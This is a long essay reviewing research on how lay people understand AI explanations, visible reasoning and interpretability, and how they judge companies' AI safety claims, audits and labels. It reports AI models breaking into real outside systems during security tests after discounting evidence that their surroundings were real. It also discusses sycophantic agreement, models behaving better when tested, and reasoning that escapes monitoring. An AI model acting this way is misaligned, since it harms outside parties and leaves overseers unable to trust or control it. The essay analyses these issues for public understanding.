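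In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this detour was mostly unnecessary. In preliminary audits of one open language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate poles. Many neurons that seemed to respond to an odd mixture of things turned out to respond to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentage depends on what counts as one job.

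In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) came to a similar view by looking at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One of their neurons adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for John the Gospel writer. An automated description of what activates this neuron didn't mention John, so someone who had read only that description could not have guessed what the neuron does to the output.

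inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, disputes how "clean" language models are. It measured how many neurons a model must keep active to leave its predictions almost unchanged. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about 14,000 per token, and the largest about 286,000. inneratom-ai hasn't yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate, and both findings could be true, since each neuron might have a clear job while hundreds of thousands of them help to produce one word. But in that case, any explanation short enough for a newspaper leaves out nearly everything that happened, and a lay reader has no way of knowing whether the missing parts matter.

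### The feeling of understanding

In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. After trying to write out, step by step, how the devices worked, participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for devices than for facts or procedures, perhaps because people mistake seeing a device's parts for knowing how it works. Many daily AI users in the Rutgers survey said they understood the basics of AI. They might also lower their ratings if asked to write those basics down.

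An explanation that shows people some parts of an AI could produce the same illusion. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested this on people without technical training, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online. Participants used a kind of spreadsheet to study SHAP explanations of individual decisions and tried to work out how the model behaved in general. They felt they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding. Asking only whether the explanations had helped would not have revealed this drop.

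Explanations can also appeal to people for the wrong reasons. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with an irrelevant remark about the brain. The remark made bad explanations more satisfying to people with no training in neuroscience and to students taking a neuroscience course, but not to experts. Interpretability researchers borrow the word "neuron" from neuroscience, and Anthropic's information sheet compares language models to the human brain, so a claim like "we found the neuron responsible" may have a similar appeal. Weisberg and colleagues measured satisfaction, though, and people can find an explanation satisfying without believing it.

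Even an explanation with no content might increase trust. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) had 30 people use a prototype app that recommended food. Some got no explanation, some got a real one, and some got a "placebic" one, which has the form of a reason but conveys no information. An example would be "We recommend this meal because our algorithm selected it." Placebic explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as real ones, but with only 30 people, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between them.

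Technical training changes how people read an explanation, but doesn't necessarily stop them from trusting it too much. A case study in *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) found hints that people familiar with computing differed from others in how confident and understandable they found a system's explanations. In a follow-up, *The Who in Explainable AI* (2021), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues showed simulated robots to people with and without a background in AI. One robot gave reasons in sentences, another only announced its moves, and a third displayed numbers. Both groups trusted the numbers more than was warranted. People with an AI background thought they could use them to diagnose the robot's behaviour, while the others took them as a sign of intelligence.

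### Seeing the whole model

People might misjudge these systems because the explanations are incomplete. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested what happens when people can see everything. Their four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, used a model far simpler than a chatbot, a formula for the price of a New York apartment. In its shortest version the formula was

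price = $350,000 × bathrooms + (a fixed amount × floor area) + a constant.

In the first experiment, some participants saw this formula and others saw a longer one with eight factors. Two more groups saw only the factors from one of these formulas, without the numbers attached to them. All four groups saw the same predictions.

Participants who saw the short formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They also said they were slightly more confident in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, than people who saw the eight-factor model as a black box. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely.

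The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was chosen because the formula would overprice it. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, although hardly anyone would pay that much for them. People who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States.

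Later experiments suggest that people who saw the model's formula were so busy with it that they overlooked unusual apartments. When the researchers pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Participants who saw the formula also got better at correcting the model's mistakes when they estimated every price before seeing the model.

These results concern a kind of model decades older than chatbots, and nobody can show a lay person a whole language model. But they do show that full transparency would not be enough. As with social media feeds, people who can predict a system in ordinary cases may still not notice when it goes wrong in an unusual one.

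### Longer explanations

Chatbots can explain their answers in fluent prose, which seems easier to judge than a formula. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was correct, based on its explanation. Most of the questions were too hard for participants to answer on their own.

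The researchers measured how often people were more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59% to 60%. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, scored 75% to 78%. The models therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

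In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, and the shortest, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", were about nine. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no real difference than if there was one.

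People were better at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones when the wording matched the model's internal probability. Steyvers and colleagues found this by selecting the cases in which answers with a low internal probability were worded as uncertain and answers with a high one as confident. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old, and newer ones may express doubt differently. But the experiment shows that one accurate signal of a model's internal confidence can be more useful to a lay person than a longer explanation.

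### Does visible reasoning help people catch mistakes?

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge whether answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Five groups of 25 saw different material alongside the answers. One group saw the model's raw reasoning, and another saw a summary of it, which is closer to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users. Two other groups saw arguments that another model had written afterwards. One of these groups saw only arguments for the answer, and the other saw arguments for and against it.

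| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanations rated helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | Not asked |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

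In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the raw reasoning accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and practically the same share of the wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that raw reasoning makes people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. The improvement is uncertain, though, because each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the margin of error on a difference between groups is at least 13 points either way. The apparent advantage of seeing both sides, a 7-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers, is well within that margin.

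Which explanation works best also depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right with probability *p*, and people accept a share *h* of its right answers and a share *f* of its wrong ones, then the share of judgements they get right is

*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*).

In the experiment the AI was right half the time (*p* = 0.5), and people judged about 60% of its answers correctly, whether they saw raw reasoning or arguments for and against. If they kept the same habits with an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would judge 74% correctly with raw reasoning and 67% with arguments for and against. With an AI that was right only 20% of the time, those figures would be 52% and 56%. People might well change their habits if they noticed how often the AI was right. Still, an explanation that encourages people to accept answers could be useful for homework and harmful for judging a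 rare, dangerous kind of mistake.

As the last column of the table shows, participants found the argument for the answer most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached it, even though a different model had written that argument afterwards. They found the raw reasoning, which DeepSeek-R1 had produced on the way to its answer, least helpful. When people found the raw reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Some may have called the reasoning helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right, but either way, feeling that they understood was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct.

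In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into a model's reasoning. They gave 800 people one moral scenario each, with a picture, the model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error.

| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
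| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Most people did not notice missing steps, even though the question had invited them to look for errors. People using a chatbot at home get no such prompt. Missing steps were also the most common error in the reasoning that models produced without tampering. Confident wording, such as "it is evident that", reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 40% (*e*^−0.49 ≈ 0.61), but made no detectable difference to trust.

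People's trust in the system correlated strongly with their agreement with its verdict (*r* = 0.82). Park and colleagues take this as evidence that people judge reasoning by its conclusion. That is probably part of the explanation, but trust also fell by about a point when the reasoning contradicted itself or contained an invented detail, which are the kinds of error people tended to notice.

Presenting explanations more clearly may not help lay people judge a model better. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), 80 people judged a model's work on mathematical word problems. They found reasoning rewritten for ordinary users more useful and easier to follow than standard reasoning. But they didn't trust it significantly more, judge it more accurately or correct it more often, though a study this small could have missed a modest benefit.

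### What the written reasoning leaves out

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell how a model uses its own reasoning, whereas the experiments above tested whether people could judge an answer. They took texts that two open models had written while solving easy arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the later sentence had depended on the deleted one.

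Eighty university graduates answered 50 questions, each asking which of four sentences in a model's text a later sentence had depended on. They got 29% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Neither a technical education nor frequent use of AI made a noticeable difference. People scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's texts but only 21% on Qwen-3's, which is below chance.

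One question involved a man who runs 60-metre sprints. The model's statement that each sprint is 60 metres depended on its earlier remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which most readers would skip as filler. When the researchers removed that remark, the model instead wrote about what it should work out first. It may well have mentioned the 60 metres a sentence later and reached the same total. The experiment therefore shows that people misread how one sentence leads to the next, but not whether they also misread why the model gave its final answer.

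Visible reasoning can be an incomplete record because most of a model's computation doesn't appear in the text. To choose each token, the model passes thousands of numbers through many layers of neurons. If it has 100,000 tokens to choose from, its choice conveys at most about 17 bits of information (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6), a tiny part of what it calculated. The model can reuse its internal results for later tokens, so a result can affect the answer without appearing in the text. The text on the screen may also be a summary of what the model wrote.

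Models seem to be doing more of their reasoning without writing it out. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into inspecting models' internal activity directly.

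### Reading it as a confession

Suppose a chatbot's visible reasoning includes the sentence "The user seems upset, so I'll agree with them", and the chatbot then agrees with something false. Someone with the intentional picture has good reason to read this as a confession, because it is in the first person, looks private, and includes a motive. Someone with the prediction picture would say the sentence made an agreeable answer more likely. They could check by deleting the sentence, as Levy and colleagues did, and seeing whether the chatbot still agreed.

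Both readers might correctly predict that the chatbot will flatter people again, but they disagree about what the sentence is evidence of. A human confession is convincing partly because the speaker usually loses something by making it. A model has no such loss to face, and its training may have shaped the reasoning it writes as well as its answers.

The larger danger is that reasoning with no confession in it will falsely reassure people. Anyone who thinks the text shows all of a model's thoughts will take clean reasoning as strong evidence that the model is safe, but it is reassuring only if an unsafe model would probably have given itself away. Someone who starts out 50% sure that a model is safe, and thinks an unsafe one would give itself away 95% of the time, would end up 95% sure after reading clean reasoning. If the true rate is 60%, they should be only 71% sure.

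Researchers' language may encourage the intentional reading. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe a method for finding concepts that a model is ready to put into words, including some that never appear in its output. They compare these concepts to the thoughts a person is conscious of and call their method "a window into a model's thought processes". They also say that they take no position on whether models have subjective experience, but a news report could easily leave that out.

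Palod's results are some evidence against the worry about confessions. Participants rated raw reasoning lowest for showing how the AI reached its answer, so they hardly treated it as a direct view of the AI's thinking. But the reasoning they read was about physics and chemistry. People may react differently to reasoning about a user's feelings or about avoiding detection, which none of these experiments used.

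### How to test a claim about a feature

None of these experiments told people about a neuron or a feature inside a language model and measured what they believed afterward. The closest evidence, from explanations of loans, apartment prices and exam answers, suggests that people would find such a claim satisfying and overlook what it leaves out, but a direct test wouldn't be hard to run.

Researchers could first find out how participants think AI works, preferably by having them predict what a chatbot will do. They could then tell everyone that a chatbot often agrees with users' false statements, and randomly add one of four endings:

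- Nothing further.
- An empty explanation: a feature linked to agreeing with people is active when the chatbot agrees with people.
- An explanation with strong evidence: when engineers switched the feature off, false agreement fell from 40% of replies to 5%, and switching off randomly chosen features changed nothing.
- An explanation with weak evidence: switching the feature off reduced false agreement from 40% to 38%, no more than switching off random features did.

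Participants would say how likely it was that the feature caused the behaviour. They would also predict what the chatbot would do with the feature switched off, in similar conversations and in very different ones, such as writing a reference for a lazy employee. They would rate their understanding before and after explaining in their own words what the engineers had found.

If the empty explanation convinced people as much as the one with strong evidence, a claim about a feature would be working as a placebo. If strong and weak evidence convinced them equally, people would be responding to the idea that someone had looked inside the model, regardless of what they found. A version that used "component" instead of "neuron" or "feature" could test whether the vocabulary matters, and adding a group of experts would show whether training helps, as it did in Weisberg's experiment.

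How people think AI works should affect their predictions more than whether they accept the claim. People who think programmers write rules for AI would probably expect the behaviour to vanish everywhere once the feature is off, while those who think the chatbot wants to please people would probably expect it to find another way. To change how some participants think AI works, researchers could first show them Chen's video about how models generate text, which made people warier of answers that contradicted themselves.

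The experiment would need about 390 people per ending to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two endings (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392). It would need about four times as many to detect that this difference is 0.2 standard deviations larger among people with one picture of AI than among people with another, even if the two pictures are equally common.

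## When do people believe a company that says its AI is safe?

Hardly anyone outside an AI company can search its models for features or repeat its safety tests, so when the company says its AI is safe, most people can only decide how much to trust the claim. The information they can use to decide depends partly on the kind of assurance the company gives.

### Four kinds of assurance

"We trained it to have good values" describes what the developers tried to do, so an honest company could say it about a model whose training had failed. Outsiders can compare the stated values with what the model writes to them, but not with what it would do in situations they can't set up. Someone who thinks an AI follows rules its programmers wrote might also take "values" to mean those rules, and so hear a much firmer guarantee than the company can give.

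"We tested it" is better evidence, because a system can fail a test. But the value of that evidence depends on whether the company also reports failures. Suppose an unsafe system has a 30% chance of passing any one test, and the company runs five independent tests and announces only the passes. The company then has an 83% chance of having at least one pass to announce (1 − 0.7^5). The same pass would be much better evidence if the company had promised in advance to run a single test and publish the result.

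A company that says outsiders checked its AI could truthfully mean either contractors or an independent organisation. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) treats these as separate kinds of audit, alongside audits by the company's own staff. Internal auditors can see more, but companies don't usually publish the findings. Independent auditors may not get to see internal processes that the company treats as trade secrets.

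Tests of today's model can't show whether a company will keep a promise to stop if its AI becomes dangerous. People can still ask whether the company has said what would count as dangerous and who would decide, how much money it would lose by stopping, and whether it has kept similar promises before.

### Judging an expert without being one

The problem is much older than AI. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, describes a layperson who has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe something. The layperson's reasons are about the expert. For example, a reader who learns that a safety team is careful and well qualified knows more about the team but has no new evidence about the model.

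Hardwig thinks it is rational to believe experts on this basis, because otherwise most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational. Scientists also believe each other on this basis. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone, and many of whom wouldn't have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

Hardwig also concludes that a layperson who accepts that someone is an expert can't rationally refuse to defer to them, because only the expert can judge whether the layperson's objections are any good. The exceptions are when the layperson suspects that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or covering for colleagues, or is unwilling to admit a mistake. Hardwig argues that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments for themselves.

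On this view, a person who responds to a safety announcement by asking what the company stands to gain is asking one of the few relevant questions that a layperson can judge. But a company's motive to mislead is only a reason not to take its word, not evidence that the AI is dangerous.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects to Hardwig's description of this kind of trust as "blind". Imagine sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe them, until you open your eyes and see that they are wearing a blindfold. Facts about a speaker can therefore make a large difference to whether we should believe them, even if we can't check what they say. Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice could use to choose between rival experts:

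- the arguments that each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who are qualified to assess experts think of them, including the credentials they have awarded
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice can't assess. Novices can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other has no reply, which is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply is a weaker sign, since debaters and witnesses can be coached to give one. Companies with large communications departments can presumably get the same coaching.

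Counting the experts on each side can also mislead, because some of them may just be repeating others. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The point can be put in terms of odds. Suppose that expert A has called a system safe, and expert B now says the same. B's statement should multiply the odds that the system is safe by

P(B says "safe" | A said "safe", system safe) / P(B says "safe" | A said "safe", system unsafe).

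If B always repeats what A says, both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. If B investigates independently, B is more likely to say "safe" when the system is safe than when it isn't, so B saying "safe" raises the odds.

Hardwig and Goldman ask when people *should* trust an expert. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues focus more on how people actually protect themselves from being misled. They argue that people consider whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the claim fits what they already believe. A person's picture of AI could matter most when they judge that fit. For instance, someone who thinks a chatbot looks up stored answers may find "it passed our tests" believable without thinking much about who said it.

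### What Anthropic said about four break-ins

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic discussed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been given the impression that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It also offered some reassurance, saying it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. The four cases did not include a separate incident that UK government testers reported.

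Goldman's five sources give a lay reader some help with this. The first is Anthropic's argument. Anyone can understand that somebody connected a test to the internet by mistake, but few readers could judge for themselves, from a model's records, whether it tried to conceal something.

CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report that Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. This makes it easier to believe the part of the account about models breaking into outside systems during tests, but it isn't evidence about whether Claude concealed anything.

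Many people qualified to assess Anthropic have a low opinion of it. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and more than 1,000 people signed it within a week. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, so they probably weren't all following one leader. But signing the statement doesn't mean that each of them investigated the company independently, and some, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, are best known for work in other fields. The statement's main complaint was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. That is a reason to doubt the company's judgement or sincerity, but it has little to do with what its models did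 in four tests.

Anthropic's admission that its models were misaligned is easier to believe than its assurance that they concealed nothing, because the admission hurts the company and the assurance helps it. The admission would be less persuasive if Anthropic expected someone else to reveal the break-ins anyway, since it would then have had a good reason to speak first.

The statement's organisers point out that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. This part of its track record is probably the most useful fact for deciding whether to believe a promise like "we will stop if it becomes dangerous", though it matters less for a report about something that has already happened.

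A careful layperson could reasonably conclude that the break-ins happened much as Anthropic said and remain undecided about concealment. But reaching this view takes some knowledge, such as knowing that an AI can be misaligned without hiding anything.

The story of an OpenAI model's escape horrified many participants in the Engagious dial tests, but they heard it in a script written to warn them about AI. Their reaction may not show how the public reads companies' disclosures. Someone reading a company's own assessment would also learn that the company had investigated, which might or might not reassure them.

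### Labels and certificates

Experiments on labels give a better idea of how people respond when someone vouches for an AI. Scharowski and colleagues used the Swiss Digital Trust Label, which an organisation can display once its product has passed an outside audit. The audit covers 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction.

Researchers surveyed 302 Swiss adults who matched the population in age and gender. Participants each chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as diagnosing an illness or deciding on a loan. They rated both from 0 to 100, read about a label for AI systems, and rated both again as if the AI had received it.

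| Use of AI | Rating | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Trust | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| High stakes | Willingness to use | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Low stakes | Trust | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Low stakes | Willingness to use | 71.5 | 76.2 |

All four ratings rose with the label, and they rose more when the stakes were high. But people still trusted high-stakes AI with the label less than low-stakes AI without it. The same people rated the AI with and without the label, so they could easily guess that it was supposed to make a difference. The foundation behind the label contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey, though the researchers say it played no part in the design or analysis.

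Only 55% of participants said that the label addressed their concerns about AI. In separate interviews with 12 people, some pointed out that the label left out how often the AI was right, and worried that it could encourage "blind trust". Only two of the 12 understood "fair user interaction" as the label's designers meant it. A person can therefore trust a certified product more while misunderstanding what the auditors certified.

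*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of repeated ratings by showing the label to only some participants. Its first two experiments, with 128 and 232 people, involved a fictional system called MyJob that decides whom to invite to job interviews. Participants who saw the label also read that experts had checked the system. They trusted the system more than participants who saw no label, and a label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain one.

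In the second experiment, the detailed label raised trust in the system's competence by 2.6 points on a seven-point scale. In the third, with 846 people in the UK, the same label raised it by only about 0.8 points. The third sample was larger and closer to the general population, so its figure is probably the better guide to the real effect. De Almeida and colleagues found no clear sign that the label worked better when the stakes were high, although the Swiss survey had suggested it would.

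In the third experiment, seeing a labelled system also lowered people's trust in the competence of an unlabelled one. That would be sensible if the unlabelled system had failed an audit, but perhaps nobody had audited it. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, found that people had an intermediate level of trust in AI products when no label gave information about data security and privacy. Those participants seem to have treated the absence of a label as missing information, whereas de Almeida and colleagues told their participants that the second system had not received a certificate.

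De Almeida and colleagues also measured what they call affective trust, using statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being". In the third experiment, the MyJob label raised agreement with such statements by 0.9 to 1 point, at least as much as it raised trust in the system's competence. Nothing in the description of the audit implied that software could care about anyone. Some participants may have meant that MyJob's makers cared, but the result could also mean that safety certificates push people towards the intentional picture.

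In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then answer questions about AI that assists drivers. The choice of word made no detectable difference to how much people blamed the AI for poor outcomes, how confident they would be driving with it, or how much they accepted the technology overall.

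Answers did differ on two of eight more specific questions. People who had read about "trustworthy" AI were more likely to agree that it would be easy to learn to use (*p* = 0.048) and that it cares about our well-being (*p* = 0.003). With eight independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be about 34% (1 − 0.95^8), so the first finding could easily be luck. The second passes a stricter threshold for eight tests (0.05 / 8 ≈ 0.006). However, the guidelines for "trustworthy" AI had said that it should care about ethical norms, so some participants may have been repeating what they had read. Everybody read about one kind of AI or the other, so the experiment can't show whether either word increases trust compared with saying nothing.

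### Testing a chatbot yourself

People who doubt a company's safety claims can look for problems in its chatbot themselves. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to talk to a chatbot about anything they liked and flag any replies they considered problematic, questionable or unfair. Many didn't find the problems they had expected. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy on average, whether or not they had found anything wrong.

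Looking for problems and finding none is some evidence that problems are rare, but in this case the evidence was weak. The participants had 551 conversations, or about two each. If a fault appears in one conversation in 50, someone who has two conversations has a 96% chance of never encountering it (0.98^2). Participants also often looked for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts, according to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*. A person can confirm that a chatbot won't explain how to make a bomb and still miss a subtle bias. Hardwig similarly said that a layperson who asks human experts the right questions will catch only the more obvious frauds.

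Trust also rose among people who did find problems, which is harder to explain. Tolsdorf and colleagues think that users tend to see a chatbot's replies as deliberate and reasoned, although they are probabilistic, and judge the chatbot by its usefulness and performance. If so, people's picture of AI affects what they learn from a test. Someone who pictures AI as making predictions would expect a different answer next time and might keep trying, while someone who thinks the chatbot has considered the question may feel that one good answer settles it. But this is an interpretation, and half an hour with a helpful chatbot might increase trust even among people who weren't looking for problems.

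Companies that invite the public to try their chatbots could gain trust without providing much evidence of safety. Someone who asks a few trick questions and gets polite refusals may feel they have checked the company's claim themselves.

### Who people want to do the checking

When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award a label for AI, 49% of answers named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) agreed less with one another, and some preferred that companies certify themselves.

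Americans also seem to trust independent experts and nonprofits more than politicians or technology companies to set limits on AI. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* reports this result from an early 2026 survey of 2,036 people by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. In the same survey, 90% said it was important for someone to verify that AI products for children are safe before children use them. The finding about nonprofits suits Fathom, but it fits the low confidence in US companies that Pew found.

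In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 65% of 1,330 US citizens said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 53% among Republicans, 77% among Democrats, and 43% even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country. These figures measure demand for regulation, not disbelief in what companies say.

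Trusting what a chatbot says is different from believing a company that says its AI is safe. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. Between 63% and 70% had at least some trust in the accuracy of chatbots' information on subjects such as health, elections and the law. Of all respondents, 77% were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% were worried about the risks, so at least 47% were both.

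Fathom, Annenberg and the British researchers had all finished collecting answers by March 2026, so their results can't show how people reacted to Anthropic's disclosures months later, the November statement, or the agreement that the White House announced on December 3. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

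The agreement gives people some of the outside checking they say they want, but perhaps not the kind they have in mind. Scharowski's interviewees said auditors should have no financial ties to the companies they audit, but under the agreement the companies will hire the auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. People who hear in January that "outside auditors checked it" won't know from that alone what standards the auditors used.

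### Doubting the machine or doubting the company

A person who disbelieves a company's safety assurance may think the company is lying, or that it is honest but mistaken. These two doubts can produce the same survey answer but need very different remedies.

Let *h* be the chance, in a person's opinion, that the company would call its AI safe only if it sincerely believed so. Let *r* be the chance that the AI is safe if a sincere company says it is, and *b* the chance that it is safe if the company would have said so regardless. The person's belief that the AI is safe, after hearing the assurance, should then be

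*h* × *r* + (1 − *h*) × *b*.

The table uses invented numbers for two people, with *b* at 50% for both.

| Person | Belief after the assurance | If an auditor removed all doubt about honesty (*h* = 100%) | If better tests removed all doubt about the technology (*r* = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly doubts the technology (*h* = 80%, *r* = 70%) | 66% | 70% | 90% |
| Mainly doubts the company (*h* = 40%, *r* = 95%) | 68% | 95% | 70% |

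Suppose two people are almost equally sure that a company's AI is safe, but the first doubts that the company's tests are good enough and the second doubts that the company reported them truthfully. An honest auditor who only confirmed that the reports were truthful would convince the second person but make little difference to the first. Better tests would convince the first person but make little difference to the second.

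How people think AI works should mainly affect *r*. Someone who suspects that an AI behaves well because it knows it is being tested has reason to doubt the result even if the company is honest. The value of *h* depends more on what people think of companies, and perhaps of the politicians close to them.

Many people seem to doubt AI companies' motives. Companies know more about their own models than governments do, so if people cared only about competence, more than 5% of the Swiss answers should have named a company. Some respondents may have chosen the government because it can punish companies that break the rules, but that also suggests they don't expect companies to behave well without being forced to. The opposite shifts in Republicans' and Democrats' confidence in AI companies also suggest that doubt about motives is common.

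People also doubt the technology itself. The Swiss interviewees who asked for accuracy figures wanted to know whether the AI worked, and even an honest company might be wrong about that. People also trusted AI less to diagnose illnesses and decide on loans than to recommend music, before anyone mentioned a company. These results don't show whether doubt about the company's honesty or doubt about the technology is more common when a company says its AI won't deceive people or resist control, because the surveys and experiments were about AI products and regulation in general.

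An experiment could separate the two. Neither Scharowski nor de Almeida compared a label from an independent body with the same label from the company that made the product. Researchers could show everyone the same announcement that a model had passed a safety test, but randomly vary who had run the test (the company or a government institute) and how hard the test was to fake (announced in advance or disguised as ordinary use). They would first ask people how they thought AI worked, then ask how likely the model was to be safe, both before and after the announcement.

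If people mainly doubt the company's motives, changing who ran the test should make a large difference however they picture AI. If they mainly doubt the technology, disguising the test should make the larger difference, especially to people who think an AI might behave better when it knows it is being tested. The word "government" might also reassure people without their considering whether the institute had access to the model. Adding a version in which the institute had seen only the company's summary would test that.

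## Does knowing more about AI change which claims people accept?

Americans who know more about what AI can do seem more worried about where it is heading. Bryson Gillette's *Findings from a National Survey of Adults* (2025) reports a September and October 2025 poll of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The pollsters asked whether AI could already do each of 16 things and, if not, when it would be able to. They classed people with at least 12 right answers as high scorers (24% of the sample), those with 8 to 11 as moderate (61%) and the rest as low (15%).

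| Opinion | High scorers | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to build superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| AI becoming impossible to control is a good reason not to build it | 77% | 66% | 52% |
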